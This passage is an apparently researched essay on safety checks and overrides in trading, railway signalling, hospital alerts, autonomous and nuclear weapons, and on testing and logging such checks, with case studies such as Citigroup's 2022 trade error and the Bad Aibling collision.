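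In its public announcement, the FCA (2024) says US$189 billion passed the blocks, while the Prudential Regulation Authority says US$196 billion. The difference comes from the seven orders that left the order system but didn't trade. The trading system rejected them because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday.

The trading system divided the orders into small pieces to sell through the day, which is the main reason the loss was not far larger. It also suspended an order if the share's price moved past a threshold. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since, so the system suspended only eight orders.

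People were also supposed to monitor such trades. The staff who normally did so were on leave and had handed their duties to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. While the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other desks and read the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team emailed about those eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

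The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07, when a risk display showed a rapidly growing short position instead of the expected long one. The trader made several attempts to cancel and succeeded at 09:10:30. By then, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost US$48 million, and the regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

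Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard block to the total value of a basket since 2013, and in 2022 the limit was US$4 billion, but London had no such block. The FCA found that such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket, and Citigroup introduced one in London eleven days after the incident. It also cut the hard limit on a single share order from US$2 billion to US$250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%.

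Even so, US$4 billion is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed one extra zero, the resulting US$580 million basket would have stayed under the new limit on total value and triggered the soft block. The pop-up also needed correcting, because a hard block on extreme mistakes leaves ordinary ones to the soft blocks.

### Bad Aibling, 9 February 2016: an override used against a working check

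A Citigroup trader dismissed soft blocks without reading them. A signaller at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, used a procedure meant for faulty equipment to bypass an interlocking that was working.

BEU's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2023) is the official investigation report. Two passenger trains were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor station, on an otherwise single-track stretch of line. The eastbound train, from Munich, was more than five minutes late. The westbound train, from Rosenheim, reached Kolbermoor on time and waited.

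| Time | Eastbound train | Westbound train |
|---|---|---|
| 06:40:47 | On its way to Bad Aibling | Arrives at Kolbermoor |
| 06:42:41 | Arrives at Bad Aibling | Waiting |
| 06:43:38 | Leaves Bad Aibling on a substitute signal | Waiting |
| 06:45:02 | Approaching the next stop, Kurpark | Leaves Kolbermoor |
| 06:45:14 | Arrives at Kurpark | On the single track |
| 06:45:41 | Leaves Kurpark and passes a second substitute signal | On the single track |
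| 06:46:56 | Collision | Collision |

After the collision, BEU tested the interlocking's protection against opposing routes and found that it worked. According to System Bahn, the signal at Bad Aibling would not clear for the eastbound train. The signaller then gave a substitute signal, a separate light that lets a train pass a signal still at stop. Signallers use it when the signalling has failed, according to a question put to the Bundestag, the German parliament. The signaller gave another at the next signal, just beyond Kurpark.

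The equipment set a condition for each substitute signal. At Bad Aibling the points had to be locked, and at Kurpark the section before the signal had to be occupied. Neither condition protected against a train coming the other way. Once the override removed that protection, the signaller had to rely on their own belief about where the trains were.

The control panel made that belief harder to correct. The line beyond each intermediate signal was a single block section, which only one train may occupy, but the panel showed it as two parts and lit only the part where a train stood in red. BEU found that this conflicted with the applicable rules and could not establish why the railway had built it that way in the 1970s. The panel also lacked the arrows that show the permitted direction of travel on other lines. A 1984 rule called for updating such equipment, but only as funds allowed.

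On many single lines, a signaller at each end has to agree to a change of direction. The signaller at Bad Aibling controlled Kolbermoor remotely, so there was nobody at the other end to object.

The override did not make the train go slowly either. From a standing start at Kurpark, the eastbound train covered about 1.6 kilometres in the dark in the 75 seconds before the collision, averaging nearly 80 km/h. Requiring its driver to go slowly enough to stop for anything in sight would have left more time for a warning and made the impact less violent, though it would not have stopped the westbound train.

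The signaller realised his mistake before the collision and made an emergency call ordering the trains to stop. When neither driver reacted, he made another. To make such a call, he had to hold down one button and press another for the group he wanted. Both times he chose the group for neighbouring signallers and maintenance staff, so neither driver heard him.

Eleven people died in the collision, 27 were seriously injured and 63 slightly. One of the seriously injured died two months later, so *Maßnahmen gegen menschliche Fehler im Bahnbetrieb* (Grippenkoven, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues) counts twelve deaths.

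BEU attributes the collision to several errors by the signaller in handling trains on substitute signals. It adds that incomplete feedback from the equipment, rules that were hard to apply and inadequate local instructions made the collision more likely.

Neither habit nor missed training seems to explain the errors. A counter registers each use of a substitute signal, and BEU found only twelve uses in the three months up to the accident, including the two that morning. The other ten all had a plausible reason. The signaller had passed courses on signal faults in 2010, on working without the signals' protection in 2012 and on the conditions for letting a train proceed in 2014. Rare use keeps an override from becoming a habit, but it also gives the operator little practice at a task in which the machine no longer catches mistakes.

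System Bahn warns against keeping trains on time by relaxing the procedures meant for rare faults. If those procedures noticeably disrupt the service, it argues, the problem is that faults are too frequent.

### What override rates show

Hospitals count overrides far more often than railways or banks do. AHRQ found that clinicians overrode medication alerts at high rates, though the rates varied widely between studies. Whether the overrides were appropriate depended largely on the type of alert.

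An override rate alone doesn't show how often doctors dismiss correct alerts. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts in Seoul and found that only 28 were right for the patient. Doctors overrode about 95% of the 382 alerts, and about 96% of those overrides were appropriate. The failure was that they also overrode 15 of the 28 correct alerts.

Two hospitals can have the same override rate even if doctors at one override many more correct alerts. Suppose each hospital records 100 alerts and its doctors override 90, a rate of 90%. In the first, ten alerts were correct, and the doctors followed exactly those ten. In the second, 50 were correct, but the doctors followed only ten of them, so 40 dangerous orders took effect.

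People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop paying proper attention to any of them. But hardly anyone measures it. A 2026 review of 22 earlier reviews, *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, found only one that defined how to tell whether fatigue was present, and that one used only the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

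If doctors are tired of alerts in general, they should override all types at similar rates. Ray and colleagues describe a study in which the rates differed. Doctors wrongly overrode alerts about drug interactions more often than other types, although these were not the alerts they overrode most. The doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions, perhaps because the alerts presented it badly. If so, showing the severity more clearly might help more than removing alerts, which could let dangerous orders through.

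Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. They say the idea still needs testing. Correct dismissals can make up so much of this rate that it barely falls when doctors ignore correct alerts. In Seoul, doctors responded appropriately to about 94% of the alerts. If they had ignored all 28 correct alerts, the rate would have fallen only to about 91%. A hospital would notice the danger sooner if it tracked responses to correct alerts separately.

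### Rules for a usable override

Serious blocks need to be separate from minor ones. The hard blocks on Citigroup's list required no decision from the trader, since the system had already stopped those orders, but they took up lines the trader was supposed to read. Hundreds of warnings about single shares also had the same cause. A better design would have put the total value of the basket first, compared it with what the desk usually trades, and shown the details only on request.

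An override should require more attention as the possible harm grows. If every override takes the same effort, operators learn one response and use it for all of them. A small excess might need only a click. For a larger one, the trader might have to type the total value from memory instead of approving a number on the screen. That step would have exposed the difference between US$58 million and US$196 billion. Above a fixed limit, a risk manager would also have to agree.

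An override should lift one warning on one order and then expire. Citigroup's button lifted every soft warning at once, so a trader who meant only to accept that an order was large for one share could also dismiss a warning about the value of the whole basket. A doctor who has good reason to give one patient two interacting drugs should still see the warning for the next patient. If operators keep overriding the same block for the same sound reason, the designer should correct the check rather than give them a permanent exemption.

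The override must also work when the check has failed, so it cannot depend on the check's data, power supply or software. The default after a failure should depend on whether waiting is safe. When Citigroup's system could not calculate the value of a basket, it should have refused the basket until someone supplied the value, because a delayed sale does limited harm. A flight crew cannot wait, so they need a direct way to disable a protection that has lost its data.

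Before using such an override, the operator needs to be able to tell whether the check has failed or has found a real danger. In both cases, the signaller sees a signal that will not clear. At Bad Aibling, a panel that gave the reason, such as a route already set for a westbound train, would have shown the signaller that nothing was broken. The override could also have left the working parts of the protection in place. For instance, the equipment could have withheld the substitute signal while an opposing route was set, unless a colleague elsewhere confirmed where both trains were. This would delay trains whenever the record of the route was wrong, but they would be safe while they waited at the signal.

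Finally, operators need a quick way to reverse an override. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket, and the signaller's two emergency calls went to the wrong people. Both had recognised the mistake while they could still limit the harm. A designer can test this by having operators override a block in a simulator, telling them a minute later that they were wrong, and timing how long they take to stop the order.

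## Checks on orders to use force

Unlike a mistaken sale, which a trader can partly cancel, a strike on a hospital cannot be undone. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian defence researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) therefore suggest putting a check inside the weapon, where it can still act after launch. They ask why a missile that already carries an advanced seeker (the sensor that guides it to its target) could not recognise a red cross and abort the strike a person had ordered.

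### A weapon with a few fixed prohibitions

In this design, people choose the target and enter its details as they do now. As the weapon approaches, its software checks the target area for protected symbols such as the red cross or red crescent, for protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, and for signs of surrender, including beacons. If it detects one that the target data did not indicate, it abandons the ordered attack and follows a "failsafe specification".

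Galliott and Scholz call this minimally-just AI, or MinAI. The prohibitions are few, and engineers build them in permanently instead of letting the software interpret broad rules. The software only checks whether something is present that nobody should attack, and does not judge whether the target is important enough to justify the harm.

Comparing the weapon's position with a list of hospitals is much easier than telling a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush, which is difficult even for people nearby. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the proposal, Scholz and Galliott say only that the prohibitions could "potentially" cover people who are hors de combat (out of the fight because of wounds, capture or surrender).

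Their examples also go further than their list of prohibitions. In one, a guided bomb hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. A train carries no protective emblem, occupies no listed site and cannot surrender. To abort that strike, the weapon would have to recognise civilians in general, and perhaps weigh their lives against the value of the bridge, which is the kind of reasoning the design is meant to avoid.

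They also don't specify what the weapon does after it aborts. A falling bomb can't stop and wait like a train at a signal, so a designer would need to choose an empty area in advance for it to land in, or make it destroy itself where the debris will do little harm.

### How the proposal differs from Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a broader check called the ethical governor. It sits between the part of an armed robot that proposes an attack and the parts that carry it out. It permits an attack only if the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement do not prohibit it, and if those rules also oblige the robot to attack. It then compares weapons and release points to limit harm to civilians.

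In one simulation, a drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and an occupied taxi to the south. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would damage either building, and chose one that spared both but could still kill the people in the taxi. A MinAI weapon would have recognized only the hospital. It would have aborted the attack if the hospital was inside its search area, and otherwise attacked regardless of the apartment building or the taxi.

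| | Galliott and Scholz's weapon | Arkin's governor |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decision it checks | A person's order | Mainly the robot's own proposal |
| What it tests | A few protected symbols, places and behaviours | All the prohibitions and obligations programmed for the mission, and whether the harm is proportionate |
| What happens if the test fails | The weapon abandons the attack | The robot holds fire, informs the operator and may plan again |
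| Who can override it | Staff can list an object as expected before launch, but the article describes no override afterwards | Two authorised people, if the designers include an override |

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the override in detail. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation. The operator must read an explanation of every prohibition the attack would break and tick each one. The system logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman he hoped the report to lawyers would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

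Arkin and colleagues add, however, that it may be wise to leave this override out, so that the system can err only by not firing. Stopping an attack is much easier in their design, since one operator can do it at once without reading anything.

The logic that combines these controls lets the robot fire if the governor permits the attack or the override is on, but not if both are true. An operator could therefore block a permitted attack by mistake by turning on the override.

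| Governor permits the attack | Override is on | Robot may fire |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The same setting therefore means "fire" in one situation and "stop" in another. Suppose that the governor permits an attack and an operator stops it. A moment later, the governor detects a hospital and withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the robot may now fire, although no second person has agreed. Arkin and colleagues describe the two overrides as separate procedures, so they probably did not intend this. A designer could prevent it with separate controls:

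may fire = (governor permits OR two people authorise) AND nobody has ordered a stop.

Galliott and Scholz object to the governor mainly because it is complex. Software that interprets many inputs and settles conflicts between rules has more opportunities to make a fatal error. However, their simpler check lets more unlawful attacks through, such as one on a crowded market. A commander who has seen the weapon abort other strikes might also take its failure to abort this one as a sign that the attack is lawful.

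Little evidence supports either design. Galliott and Scholz present a concept but report no trial. Arkin and colleagues tested the part of their system that briefs operators before a mission, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One scenario came from a video in which a helicopter pilot receives an order to kill a wounded man. The software displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded as intended, but the test could not show whether a real operator would have followed them.

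### Whether some attacks are always unlawful

Galliott and Scholz's argument has three premises:

1. Some attacks are always unlawful.
2. A weapon can recognise some of these attacks.
3. A weapon that recognises such an attack should not carry it out.

People who have clearly surrendered fit the first premise well. Attacking them is unlawful, whatever the military advantage, as long as they do not fight or try to escape.

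Hospitals are less suited to an automated check. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to harm their enemy, normally after a warning and a reasonable time to comply. A red cross on the roof shows that the building is protected but does not create the protection. An attack on an army post near a hospital may also be lawful if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A weapon's seeker can detect the red cross, but it cannot determine whether a warning has expired or whether soldiers are firing from the top floor.

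Galliott and Scholz address this by limiting the check to what is "unexpected". If lawyers and commanders have decided that a hospital has lost its protection, the targeting staff can include it in the target data, and the weapon will not block the attack. This lets lawful attacks proceed, but the check cannot catch a wrong decision by the staff to attack a hospital, only a failure to notice one. A commander who wanted to commit a war crime could also get past the check by listing the hospital as expected, although the log that the proposal requires would help investigators afterwards.

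### Whether a weapon can recognise them

A list of protected sites is unreliable if the records behind it are wrong. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a mission that should have involved little uncertainty, because the intended target was known and stationary. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and US databases still listed the embassy at its former address. A weapon carrying the same data would not have identified the building it hit as a protected site. Software that recognised flags or emblems might have helped, because it would have used evidence from the building itself.

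The same work contrasts this with a 1994 incident in which US fighters shot down two US helicopters over northern Iraq. The pilots faced a moving target of uncertain identity, and one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. Galliott and Scholz also want AI weapons to avoid attacks on their own side, but a check limited to protected symbols, protected sites and surrender would not have stopped this attack.

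Even when software recognises protected sites well, most of its blocks can be wrong. In an invented example, a force orders 1,000 attacks, two of which would hit a hospital that nobody had noticed. The software detects a red cross 90% of the time when one is present, and wrongly detects one in 1% of the other attacks. On average it would stop 1.8 of the two hospital attacks and about ten of the other attacks, so about 15% of its blocks would be right.

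An enemy could make this much worse by painting red crosses on legitimate targets. If it marked 50 of them, false blocks would rise to about 54 and only about 3% of all blocks would be right. The force would lose about 30 lawful attacks for each hospital strike prevented, up from between five and six. A commander might still accept that if the force could attack again the next day, but not if the target was a launcher about to fire at a city.

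Galliott and Scholz reply that such imitation is perfidy, which the law of war forbids. Strictly, perfidy means abusing protection to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Painting a red cross on an ammunition store to shield it breaks a separate rule against misusing the emblem. Galliott and Scholz accept that some fighters will ignore the law, and suggest comparing suspicious emblems with the Red Cross's records and watching from the air for new ones. Staff could then mark a false emblem as expected before the next attack. This works for an emblem that has been on a roof for a week, but not for one that appears while the missile is in flight.

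An enemy could also try to fool the software without fooling people. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers added markings to stop signs that looked like ordinary wear, and an image classifier read every altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The same technique might hide a red cross from a weapon, or make a weapon detect one that people cannot see.

Galliott and Scholz cite a second team that repeated the test with a detector, which recognised every sign. A classifier identifies an object in an already cropped picture, whereas a detector first has to find the object in a whole scene, as a weapon's seeker would. They find it hard to imagine a disguise that works at every distance, angle and light level, but they call for more research. Kevin Eykholt, who had led the original experiment, and several colleagues later used posters and stickers to hide stop signs from a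 detector as well. Their result weakens this reply, although viewing conditions vary more for a fast missile than for a camera approaching a road sign.

The enemy may damage or jam the seeker instead of disguising anything. Galliott and Scholz argue that the check is then no longer needed, because something that attacks a weapon in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object. The argument fails when an anti-aircraft gun beside a hospital disables the seeker, because the hospital is still protected. The designer therefore has to decide whether a weapon with a disabled seeker should continue or abort. Aborting would make jamming a complete defence, while continuing would remove the check whenever the enemy disables the seeker.

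Tampering with the software could do more damage than either of these. Galliott and Scholz want developers to share the code and training images openly, so that researchers can find weaknesses and poorer countries can afford the check. But an enemy could use the same material to test disguises until one worked. If many weapons used the same program, a successful disguise or a hidden change to the code could make all of them abort at once.

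### Whether the weapon should refuse

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and Arkin and colleagues apply the same standard to robots. Their answer to whether an autonomous weapon may refuse an unethical order is "an unequivocal yes". The comparison is imperfect because a soldier who refuses can explain why, listen to a correction and change his mind. A weapon with no override after launch can't be corrected this way, so its makers have to be confident about the rule for refusing orders before they build it in.

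Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, gives a reason to omit such an override in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He argues that last-minute human intervention is least reliable in combat, where operators are tired, rushed and short of information. If an operator can explain why a white van looks dangerous, he says, engineers can in principle put the same cues into a model. He concludes that commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing. With a MinAI weapon, a sudden rise in aborted attacks could be one such sign.

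Santoro assumes that the operator has no information the system lacks. This is often true in a missile's last seconds, but not always. A patrol on the ground may have just confirmed to the operator that a red cross marks an ammunition store. The operator then has independent evidence and, if the weapon still has a radio link, could act on it through a two-person override like Arkin's.

Santoro quotes the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". He adds that the directive does not specify where or how people should exercise that judgement.

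A strong recent argument for keeping a person in the decision to attack concerns mercy more than accuracy. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, suppose that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war at least as well as people. They still object because the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, so a soldier can always decide not to shoot. They recall that George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not fire at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. An autonomous weapon that attacked everyone it lawfully could would rule out such mercy and take away the target's hope of it.

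Their article is about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so it does not settle whether a weapon should refuse a human order. But its reasoning applies differently to the two designs. A MinAI weapon can only prevent an attack that a person has ordered, so Orwell would still have been free not to fire. Arkin's governor is closer to what Shany and Shereshevsky fear, because it treats an attack as obligatory when the mission's rules call for it. However, it allows fewer attacks than the law would, since legal permission alone is not enough, and an operator can stop it instantly.

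Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that the argument would be weaker against a weapon that engineers had designed to show restraint. They doubt that such a design would fully restore human choice, because the restraint would also be programmed.

The same doubt applies to MinAI if people come to depend on it. A commander who expects the weapon to abort any forbidden strike may look less carefully at the target, as drivers might look less often in the mirror. The check covers only a few cases, so being slightly less careful in all the others could lead to more deaths than the check prevents. An army could test for this in exercises by comparing the targets staff approve when they believe the check is on with those they approve when they believe it is off.

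### Nuclear weapons: always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. These demands conflict because every device that can stop a wrongful launch can also stop a proper one. If a weapon has five safety devices that fail independently, and each wrongly blocks one proper order in 1,000, then about five proper orders in 1,000 will be blocked. Engineers can reduce these failures by duplicating parts, but each duplicate might close a circuit by accident.

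Three kinds of check provide most of the corroboration.

**Authentication codes** test where an order came from. In the United States, the president confirms his identity with a code, and the order then travels as a coded message. Launch crews compare part of the message with sealed codes they hold. The coded locks that keep crews from arming some warheads also test the order's source. A match shows that the sender had access to the codes, but someone who stole them could produce one too.

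The two-person rule prevents anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or carrying out a critical step alone. In a missile control centre, two officers check the message separately, then turn keys or switches that one person could not operate at the same time. The rule guards against a rogue or confused officer. It does not apply to the president's decision to use the weapons, because no law requires another US official to agree.

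**Environmental sensing devices** test whether the weapon is moving as it would in a real delivery. A missile warhead, for example, may stay unarmed until a sensor has measured strong acceleration for as long as a launch would produce it. The jolt from dropping the warhead from a crane is violent but too short to match a launch. Other parts of the weapon respond only to a distinctive electrical signal that a fire or short circuit is very unlikely to produce.

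An accident can imitate the expected conditions. In January 1961, a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through several of the steps that normally follow a deliberate release. It did not explode because the crew had left a switch in the safe position. The fall had produced false evidence that an attack was under way, but not that anyone had ordered one. Designers therefore combine both kinds of evidence.

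Most of these checks test procedure or circumstance, not whether using the weapon is wise or lawful. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, the codes would still match, both officers would turn their keys and the warhead's sensors would detect a normal flight.

People can supply some of the judgement that automated checks lack. In 2017, General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said he would tell a president if an order was illegal and that he expected the president to ask what would be legal. An underground launch crew that has received a valid launch message has much less information and time than a general who can speak to the president.

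### What current policy settles

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects government statements on AI and nuclear weapons. Three of them matter most for the United States.

| Statement | Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | A person must do something before a weapon is used |
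| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | People must control the decision |
| US report before the May 2026 review of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | People must take part in advising the president and in carrying out the decision |

The defence act's phrase "positive human actions" rules out a machine that would launch unless somebody objected in time, because silence is not a positive action. The 2026 report covers decisions to begin or end nuclear use, and it says the human role applies in all cases. The statement by Biden and Xi is the broadest, but Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, describes the consensus it reflects as nonbinding.

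The quoted passages require human consent for nuclear use, but none of them states that consent is enough or mentions a machine that can block an order. A check that could only block a launch would still leave people to decide on it and carry it out. A 2012 US definition quoted by the Arms Control Association supports this reading. Under that definition, a human is in the loop if the weapon requires a person to select and authorise the target. A weapon with a safety device that stops it can still meet this requirement.

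"Control" could also be read more strictly to mean that a human decision must take effect, in which case a machine with a veto reduces it. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. A machine's veto could count as such an action, since it would determine whether anyone could execute the decision. The British government has separately promised to maintain "human political control" at all times, which would be hard to reconcile with a block that the prime minister could not lift.

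But the drafters were evidently concerned about machines starting a nuclear war, not about machines preventing a launch. China's 2025 white paper, for example, says the purpose of human control is "to prevent unauthorized actions". The wording therefore neither permits nor forbids a machine to refuse an order. The Association's quotation from the defence act also omits some words, so a lawyer would need the full section before relying on this reading.

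### Whether a machine should check a launch order

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command and control systems or formal decision procedures. He wants leaders to know where AI has influenced the intelligence they receive, and humans to keep making the launch decision. He does not propose a machine that blocks an order. Galliott and Scholz wrote about preventing attacks with conventional weapons, so extending their idea to a nuclear launch is an inference from their work.

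The best reason for an automated check on orders to use force is the danger of a false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that the report was false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. If the Soviet leadership had believed the report and ordered a launch, a check that used the same satellites would have let the order through, but one that also required radar to detect the missiles could have blocked it.

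A check might also catch some unlawful orders. Military lawyers review targets in advance, and software could compare an order with the list they approved. The software would block an order to attack a city not on the list, but it could not establish whether an approved attack was still proportionate. A president determined to attack the city could also tell officers to add it to the list.

The main argument against a machine check is that it could weaken deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack by convincing its enemies that it could strike back, and they would be less convinced if they believed a machine might block the response. An enemy could also attack the check itself, for example by blinding the radars so that the software found no evidence of incoming missiles. The check would then be most likely to wrongly block a response when the country was really under attack. When evidence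 is missing, a railway check can safely stop the train, but a check on nuclear orders could leave a country unable to respond.

Engineers also cannot estimate from experience how often false blocks would happen, because no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. They could test the software on simulated attacks, but they would have to guess what a real one would look like. Shanahan warns that errors could spread between connected systems and that an enemy could manipulate the data. He also argues that even the belief that a country is adding AI to its nuclear systems could alarm its rivals. Those rivals could not easily tell from outside whether the software can only block a launch or can start one.

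A check could also give rivals less reason to strike first in a crisis, if they trusted it to prevent a launch based on a false alarm. But to earn that trust, a country would have to reveal details of the check that would also help an enemy defeat it.

Shanahan notes that leaders who plan to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, may have only minutes to decide, but that in other situations they may have days or weeks. When there are only minutes, a mistaken hard block could cause a country to lose many of its land-based missiles. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate afterwards, so waiting for better evidence is less dangerous for such a country than it first appears.

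This favours checking the evidence before an order is given over blocking the order afterwards. The United States already looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, usually satellites and ground radar, before treating a warning as credible. Software could show the president whether the two agreed and whether they shared any data, while leaving the decision to people. It could also flag a launch order based on only one kind of sensor and require the commander to confirm that the president knew this. Such a warning would not stop a determined president, but it would show the president what evidence was missing without giving an enemy a way to disable the whole force.

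## Testing the check and answering for its blocks

No country can test its nuclear checks on real launch orders. A hospital's software examines thousands of ordinary orders a day, yet one of its checks can still fail for years before anyone notices.

### Rules that stopped working

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The faults were in reminders that suggested a test or a drug, but a rule that blocks an order can fail in the same ways, because it also depends on software that compares a patient's record with a condition.

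One rule suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients did not qualify for a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year, so at first nothing seemed wrong. The number of reminders then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the software and no reminder appeared for his test patients.

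His team then plotted the daily count for each of the hospital's 201 active rules. The reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while similar reminders for other ages had continued. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status but entered no values to match. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could never apply. Whoever made the change may have meant to edit a different rule.

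The other two faults produced too many reminders. A software upgrade meant to tidy the code led the system to suggest mammograms for a healthy two-month-old boy. Later, a separate drug-classification service restarted and then reported that no drug belonged to the group that includes aspirin, so doctors received reminders to prescribe such drugs to heart patients who were already taking them.

| Fault | Duration | Estimated error | How it came to light |
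|---|---|---|---|
| Changed drug code | About 39 months | 9,774 reminders too few | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Empty conditions | 850 days | 176,708 too few | The team plotted the daily counts |
| Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 too many | Users complained at once |
| Failed drug classification | 19 days | 69,592 too many | Users complained almost at once |

Wright and colleagues estimated the errors by fitting a line to the counts on normal days, allowing for growth and weekends, and comparing it with the actual counts. The same reminder can appear several times for one patient, so fewer patients were affected than the number of errors.

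The team also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one such fault and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Users' reports had revealed faults at 24 of the hospitals, while routine testing had revealed them at only nine. The sample was small and the officers chose whether to reply, so the survey cannot establish how common the faults are. It also leaves out any fault that nobody had noticed.

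Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond Boston. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine cases involving how a patient receives a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. Some produced false alerts and others omitted alerts that should have appeared.

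Real blocks can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, more than a year before a Citigroup trader entered the mistaken basket, the bank's staff switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a software bug also switched off the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one client's trade, and it had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem before the bank, whose monitoring staff received no alert because the check that should have triggered one was off.

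### A test procedure

A designer can test for such faults before the check is put into use and again after every change to the rule, the software or the data it uses. The expected result of each test should be written down beforehand, so that nobody can explain away a surprising result.

| Test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Known bad orders | A tenfold overdose, and a normal dose for a patient with a recorded allergy | The check blocks both |
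| Good but unusual orders | A very large dose of morphine for a patient who has taken opioids for years | The check allows it, or the operator can lift the block in time |
| Missing or conflicting data | No weight on record, or two weights that differ by half | The response the designer chose for that case, with a message that gives the reason |
| The whole chain | An order entered on the ordinary screen and followed to a dummy exchange or pharmacy | Nothing dangerous comes out at the far end |
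| Override under time pressure | A false block in a simulator, at night, with the usual approver away | The order takes effect while it is still useful |

Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the rule's author test it, and that the tests include rules nobody meant to change. Testing only the rule the editor meant to change would not have revealed the fault in the lead reminder.

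Test cases can also become outdated. If the hospital had kept a permanent test patient on amiodarone since 2008, that patient would have had the old code, and the reminder would have kept appearing throughout the 39 months. The tester therefore has to enter new patients the way doctors do, with a start date more than a year in the past.

Missing data can look valid. The drug-classification service returned an empty list instead of an error, and the reminder software treated that list as a fact about the drugs. Testing only a broken connection would not reveal this problem, so the tests should also include empty lists, zeros and old values that still look current.

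The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time but had not followed orders through several of them. Systems that pass their own tests can still fail together, for example when one sends a number of units and the next reads it as a sum of money. But a test of the whole chain can miss a broken check if an earlier check stops every bad order before it gets that far. The tester should run the whole chain, then switch off each check in turn in a test copy to see whether the others work without it.

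The override test should measure the time from when the block appears to when the order takes effect, including the time the operator needs to understand the block, find the right person and enter a code. A hospital might find that a pharmacist lifts a block in 20 seconds but takes 15 minutes to answer the telephone at night.

### What to record

When Wright's team tried to find out who had changed the lead rule, the log that staff kept by hand had no entry for it after 2006. A fault in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the changes, and the team eventually had to restore old backup tapes. The software should therefore record the following details for each block.

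| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The order, the time and who gave it | A reviewer can judge what the operator was trying to do |
| The evidence, with its source and age | The patient's weight may have changed since, so a link to the current record is not enough |
| The rule and its version, including the limit | A limit that is correct today may have been wrong on the day |
| What the operator saw | A reason at the bottom of a long list may never have been on the screen |
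| Any override, who used it and the reason | Repeated reasons can reveal an exception that the rule needs |
| The outcome | Only the outcome can show whether the operator abandoned the order, replaced it or carried it out by another route |

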